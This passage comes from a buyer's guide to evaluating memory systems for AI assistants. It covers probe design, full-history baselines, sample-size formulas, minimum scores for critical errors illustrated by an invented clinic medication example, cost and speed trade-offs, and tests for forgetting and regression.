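Half of the test prompts should be tasks, because AgingBench found that systems do worse when a request only implies the fact it needs. One of its direct questions is "Who is my current nutritionist?" The task version asks for a draft email to the nutritionist, and a reply with a placeholder for the name counts as wrong. Zhu and colleagues kept a task only if a model could complete it when given the relevant remarks. Buyers should do the same. Otherwise, a failure may only mean that the request was unclear.

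The test history has to be long enough to trigger whatever the product does when its memory fills up. The email agent that lost its owner's instruction had worked for weeks in a small test inbox.

### The full-context baseline

The comparison should include the answering model with the whole history and no memory system, because the benefit of memory depends heavily on the model. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on unchanged facts after 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens:

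| Memory | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6-luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 8% | 94% | 97% |
| Plain passage retrieval | 58% | 62% | 69% |
| Self-managed notebook | 19% | 87% | 92% |

Retrieval raised accuracy by 50 points with GPT-4o-mini but lowered it by 28 points with Haiku 5.5. A buyer who compared only memory systems would miss this difference.

Running the probes on an agent with no memory also helps. If that agent answers a probe correctly, the model can guess the answer, so the probe doesn't measure memory.

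### How many probes are enough?

If two systems have true accuracies of 80% and 90%, a small test could easily miss the difference or even reverse it. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes 80% statistical power as a common minimum, which means a test would detect a real difference of the expected size four times out of five.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of probes needed when both systems answer the same ones:

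$$N = (z_s+z_p)^2\,\frac{V}{(a-b)^2}, \qquad V = a(1-a)+b(1-b)-2\rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the true accuracies, $V$ is the variance of the difference between the two systems' results on a probe, and $\rho$ is the correlation between those results, which is positive if the systems tend to fail on the same probes. The values of $z_s$ and $z_p$ depend on the significance level and the power. For the usual 5% and 80%, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. If the systems' errors are unrelated, then

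$$N = \frac{7.85 \times (0.16+0.09)}{0.10^2} \approx 196.$$

Telling 80% from 90% therefore takes about 200 probes per system. The number falls if the systems' results are correlated and rises steeply as the gap shrinks:

| True accuracies | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | 59 | 32 |
| 80% and 90% | 196 | 102 |
| 80% and 85% | 903 | 454 |
| 88% and 90% | 3,838 | 1,925 |

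Language models often fail on the same questions. Across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that testing both models on the same questions cut the number needed to compare them by a median factor of 2.15. Since a buyer can't know in advance how correlated two models' failures will be, 200 questions is a sensible starting point.

These numbers are for one error type, so a buyer with three critical errors needs about 200 probes for each. The formula also assumes that probes are independent, but probes from the same history are not. If results within a history have a correlation of 0.1, a test with eight probes per history needs about 330 in total instead of 196, and one with 20 per history needs about 570. It is therefore better to spread the questions across many invented users.

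Asking each probe several times also helps, because models don't always give the same reply. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a worked example with 198 questions, where taking ten answers per question instead of one cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But if a system garbles a fact while storing it, ten replies will repeat the same mistake. To measure how much the stored memory varies, the tester has to rebuild it from the start a few times.

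### Setting a minimum

A minimum score on a task stops good results on other tasks from making up for a dangerous weakness. For example, a pharmacy might require an assistant to give the current dose at least 95% of the time.

A score of 95% on the test isn't enough to show that a system's true accuracy is at least 95%, because a slightly worse system could reach that score by luck. With 200 probes, the pharmacy could instead require at least 196 correct answers, which a system with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would achieve in only 2.6% of tests.

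This strict rule also rejects good systems. A system with a true accuracy of 98% would score below 196 in 37% of tests, and would pass three such minimums only about a quarter of the time. With 500 probes and at most 16 errors allowed, it would fail a single minimum only about 3% of the time, so tests for the most serious errors should use the most probes.

### A medication and appointment assistant

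Suppose a clinic wants an assistant that remembers patients' medicines, allergies and appointments. It requires a score of at least 196 out of 200 on tests for three critical errors. It uses the same answering model to test two memory systems and a setup that supplies the full history. All scores and times in this example are invented.

| Probes (200 of each) | Minimum | System A | System B | Full history |
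|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current dose after a change | 196 | **164** | 197 | 196 |
| Allergies mentioned once | 196 | 199 | 196 | 197 |
| Patient's medicine, not a relative's | 196 | 198 | 196 | 196 |
| Appointment details | none | 194 | 168 | 175 |
| Preferences, such as reminder times | none | 188 | 150 | 160 |
| Average | | 94.3% | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| Time per reply | | 2 s | 2 s | 25 s |

System A has the best average and leads on four of the five sets of probes, but it gives the wrong dose in 18% of cases where the dose has changed. If one request in ten is about a changed dose, System A would make 18 such errors per 1,000 requests, while System B would make between one and two. The clinic rejects System A because remembering reminder times doesn't make up for giving wrong doses.

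The full history passes all three minimums, but patients won't wait 25 seconds for a reply. That leaves System B, which has the lowest average score of the three. Its weakness on appointments is inconvenient, but the clinic could reduce it by having the assistant check the booking system.

The clinic could also ask System A's developers to fix the system. If an oracle test showed that both the old and new doses reached the answering model, the developers might add a separate list of current medicines, and the clinic would then rerun every set of probes. Even System B got three of the 200 doses wrong, so for something this serious the assistant should read the dose from the clinic's records whenever it can.

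### Comparing the survivors on cost and speed

Systems that pass the minimums can still differ greatly in speed. *Agent Memory* measured ten designs on histories of about 360,000 tokens. Answering from the full history took about 38 seconds per question with GPT-4.1-mini, while Mem0 took less than a tenth of a second. In a wider set of tests, Mem0 took about 2.2 seconds but was still the fastest system.

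Those times don't include building the memory. On five such histories, Mem0 took about four hours to build its store with a locally run model, while BM25 keyword search took less than a minute to index the text. With this step included, the energy used per correct answer ranged from about 4,100 joules for BM25 to 186,000 for Letta. BM25 also answered more questions correctly than Letta, 47.0% against 27.7%.

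The better choice depends on how people use the assistant. A memory system that needs a lot of computation to build can be worthwhile when users ask many questions about a history that rarely changes. If new sessions arrive constantly and questions are rare, a system that stores text with little processing makes more sense.

Slow memory writes can also cause wrong answers. When *Agent Memory* simulated sessions arriving every five seconds, several systems, including Mem0 and Letta, had to answer before they finished storing earlier sessions. Few people open sessions that quickly, but a patient might report a new dose and ask about it a minute later. Some test questions should therefore come immediately after a fact changes.

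### SeqMem-Eval's two stages

*Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to avoid relying on one score. Its framework, SeqMem-Eval, tests agents that learn from a series of tasks, such as programming or physics problems, and change their memory after each one. The first step is to keep the methods that are Pareto competitive, meaning that no other method is at least as good on every main requirement and better on one. The requirements might be accuracy during the series, accuracy on unseen tasks, and cost.

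In the second stage, they look at how the memory develops. They prefer methods whose accuracy on unseen tasks rises as the memory grows, and whose running average ends close to its peak. They also measure how later changes to the memory affect earlier tasks. Let $x_\tau$ be task number $\tau$ out of $T$, $M_\tau$ the memory with which the agent first meets it, and Acc equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Backward transfer after $t$ more updates is

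$$\text{BWT}(t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T-t}\bigl[\text{Acc}(x_\tau; M_{\tau+t}) - \text{Acc}(x_\tau; M_\tau)\bigr],$$

and forgetting is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T-t}\Bigl[\max_{\tau \le \tau' \le \tau+t}\text{Acc}(x_\tau; M_{\tau'}) - \text{Acc}(x_\tau; M_{\tau+t})\Bigr].$$

Suppose an agent fails a task at first, solves it after one update, and fails it again after ten. At $t = 10$, the task adds nothing to backward transfer, because the agent failed at both the start and the end. It adds 1 to the sum for forgetting, because the agent lost an ability it had gained.

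In Dong and colleagues' test of Qwen3-8B on physics questions, a method that showed the model its ten latest tasks scored 67.5%, and one that stored workflows from successful tasks scored 67.2%. Despite the similar scores, the first method's running average ended 6 points below its peak, while the second's ended only 0.3 points below. Task order could also cause such a drop, for example if the harder tasks came last, and the study used only one order for each dataset. A buyer should try several orders and include an agent without memory for comparison.

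For a deployment where some errors are critical, the choice of first-stage requirements is decisive. If the clinic had screened only on average accuracy and speed, it would have eliminated System B, which is no faster than System A and has a lower average. Dong and colleagues do not fix the requirements, so the clinic can add its three minimums. The second stage would then help it choose among systems that are safe enough.

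### Rerunning the test after a change

The clinic should repeat the test after any change to the answering model, the internal model, the note-writing instructions or the search settings. It should save a copy of the memory before an upgrade, then do paired runs like AgingBench's, one with the new version and one with the old. The clinic can also use the copy to undo a bad upgrade.

Finding no significant difference between the versions doesn't show that the new one is as good, because the test may have been too small. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses a formula that suits this problem:

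$$n = (z_s+z_p)^2\,\frac{p_d}{m^2},$$

where $p_d$ is the share of probes on which only one of the two versions is right, and $m$ is the largest drop in accuracy the buyer would tolerate. With $p_d$ at 10%, $m$ at 5 points, a 5% one-sided significance level (which lowers $z_s$ to 1.64) and 80% power, the buyer needs about 250 probes to show that the new version isn't more than 5 points worse. This assumes that the versions are in fact equally good. For a margin of 2 points, the number rises to about 1,550.

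The paper applies the formula to the stronger claim that accuracy has changed by less than $m$ in either direction. Testing that claim with 80% power takes about 39% more probes than the formula gives, but a buyer usually cares only whether the new version is worse.

### Objections

Testing for each kind of failure separately costs more than reading a leaderboard, although the model fees can be small. Zhu and colleagues paid between $1 and $18 to run one memory system on 18 histories, and about $58 for all ten systems with GPT-6-luna. These figures are lower bounds because the team reused some saved replies, and stronger models cost more. The larger expense is paying people to write and check the probes. That expense is hard to justify for an assistant that recommends films, where a public benchmark and a short trial are enough.

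Artificial probes may not resemble real requests, and they contain mistakes. An audit of AgingBench flagged 3.7% of its probes as ambiguous or otherwise faulty, even after repairs. Buyers can make probes more realistic by basing them on past conversations, with users' consent, and can keep checking a sample of replies after launch.

Testing many systems on many measures also produces winners by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models. In 19% of the simulations, at least one of the six pairs appeared significantly different at the 5% level. In the paper's comparison of six real models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs seemed to differ, but only three of those differences remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

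A buyer who compares four systems on four mechanisms makes 24 pairwise comparisons. With the same kind of correction, telling 80% from 90% would take about 380 probes per mechanism instead of 196. Minimum scores are less exposed to this problem because a system has to meet all of them, so one lucky score isn't enough. Before trusting a ranking of the systems that pass, the buyer can repeat the comparison on new probes.

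The mechanisms also interact, so testing each one separately can miss failures that occur only when two combine. Some probes should combine problems. In the clinic, a patient's dose and a relative's dose might both change several times. A repair for one problem can also make another worse. Longer notes may preserve more facts but make the right one harder to find, so the buyer should rerun all the probes after a repair, not only the ones it was meant to fix.

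An average score is a reasonable place to start. It takes little effort to get from existing benchmarks, and buyers can use it to identify systems that barely work. If one candidate scores 40% and the others score about 80% under the same conditions, the buyer can usually drop it without further tests. An average is much less useful for narrowing five good candidates to two, because the buyer may discard the one with the fewest dangerous errors.
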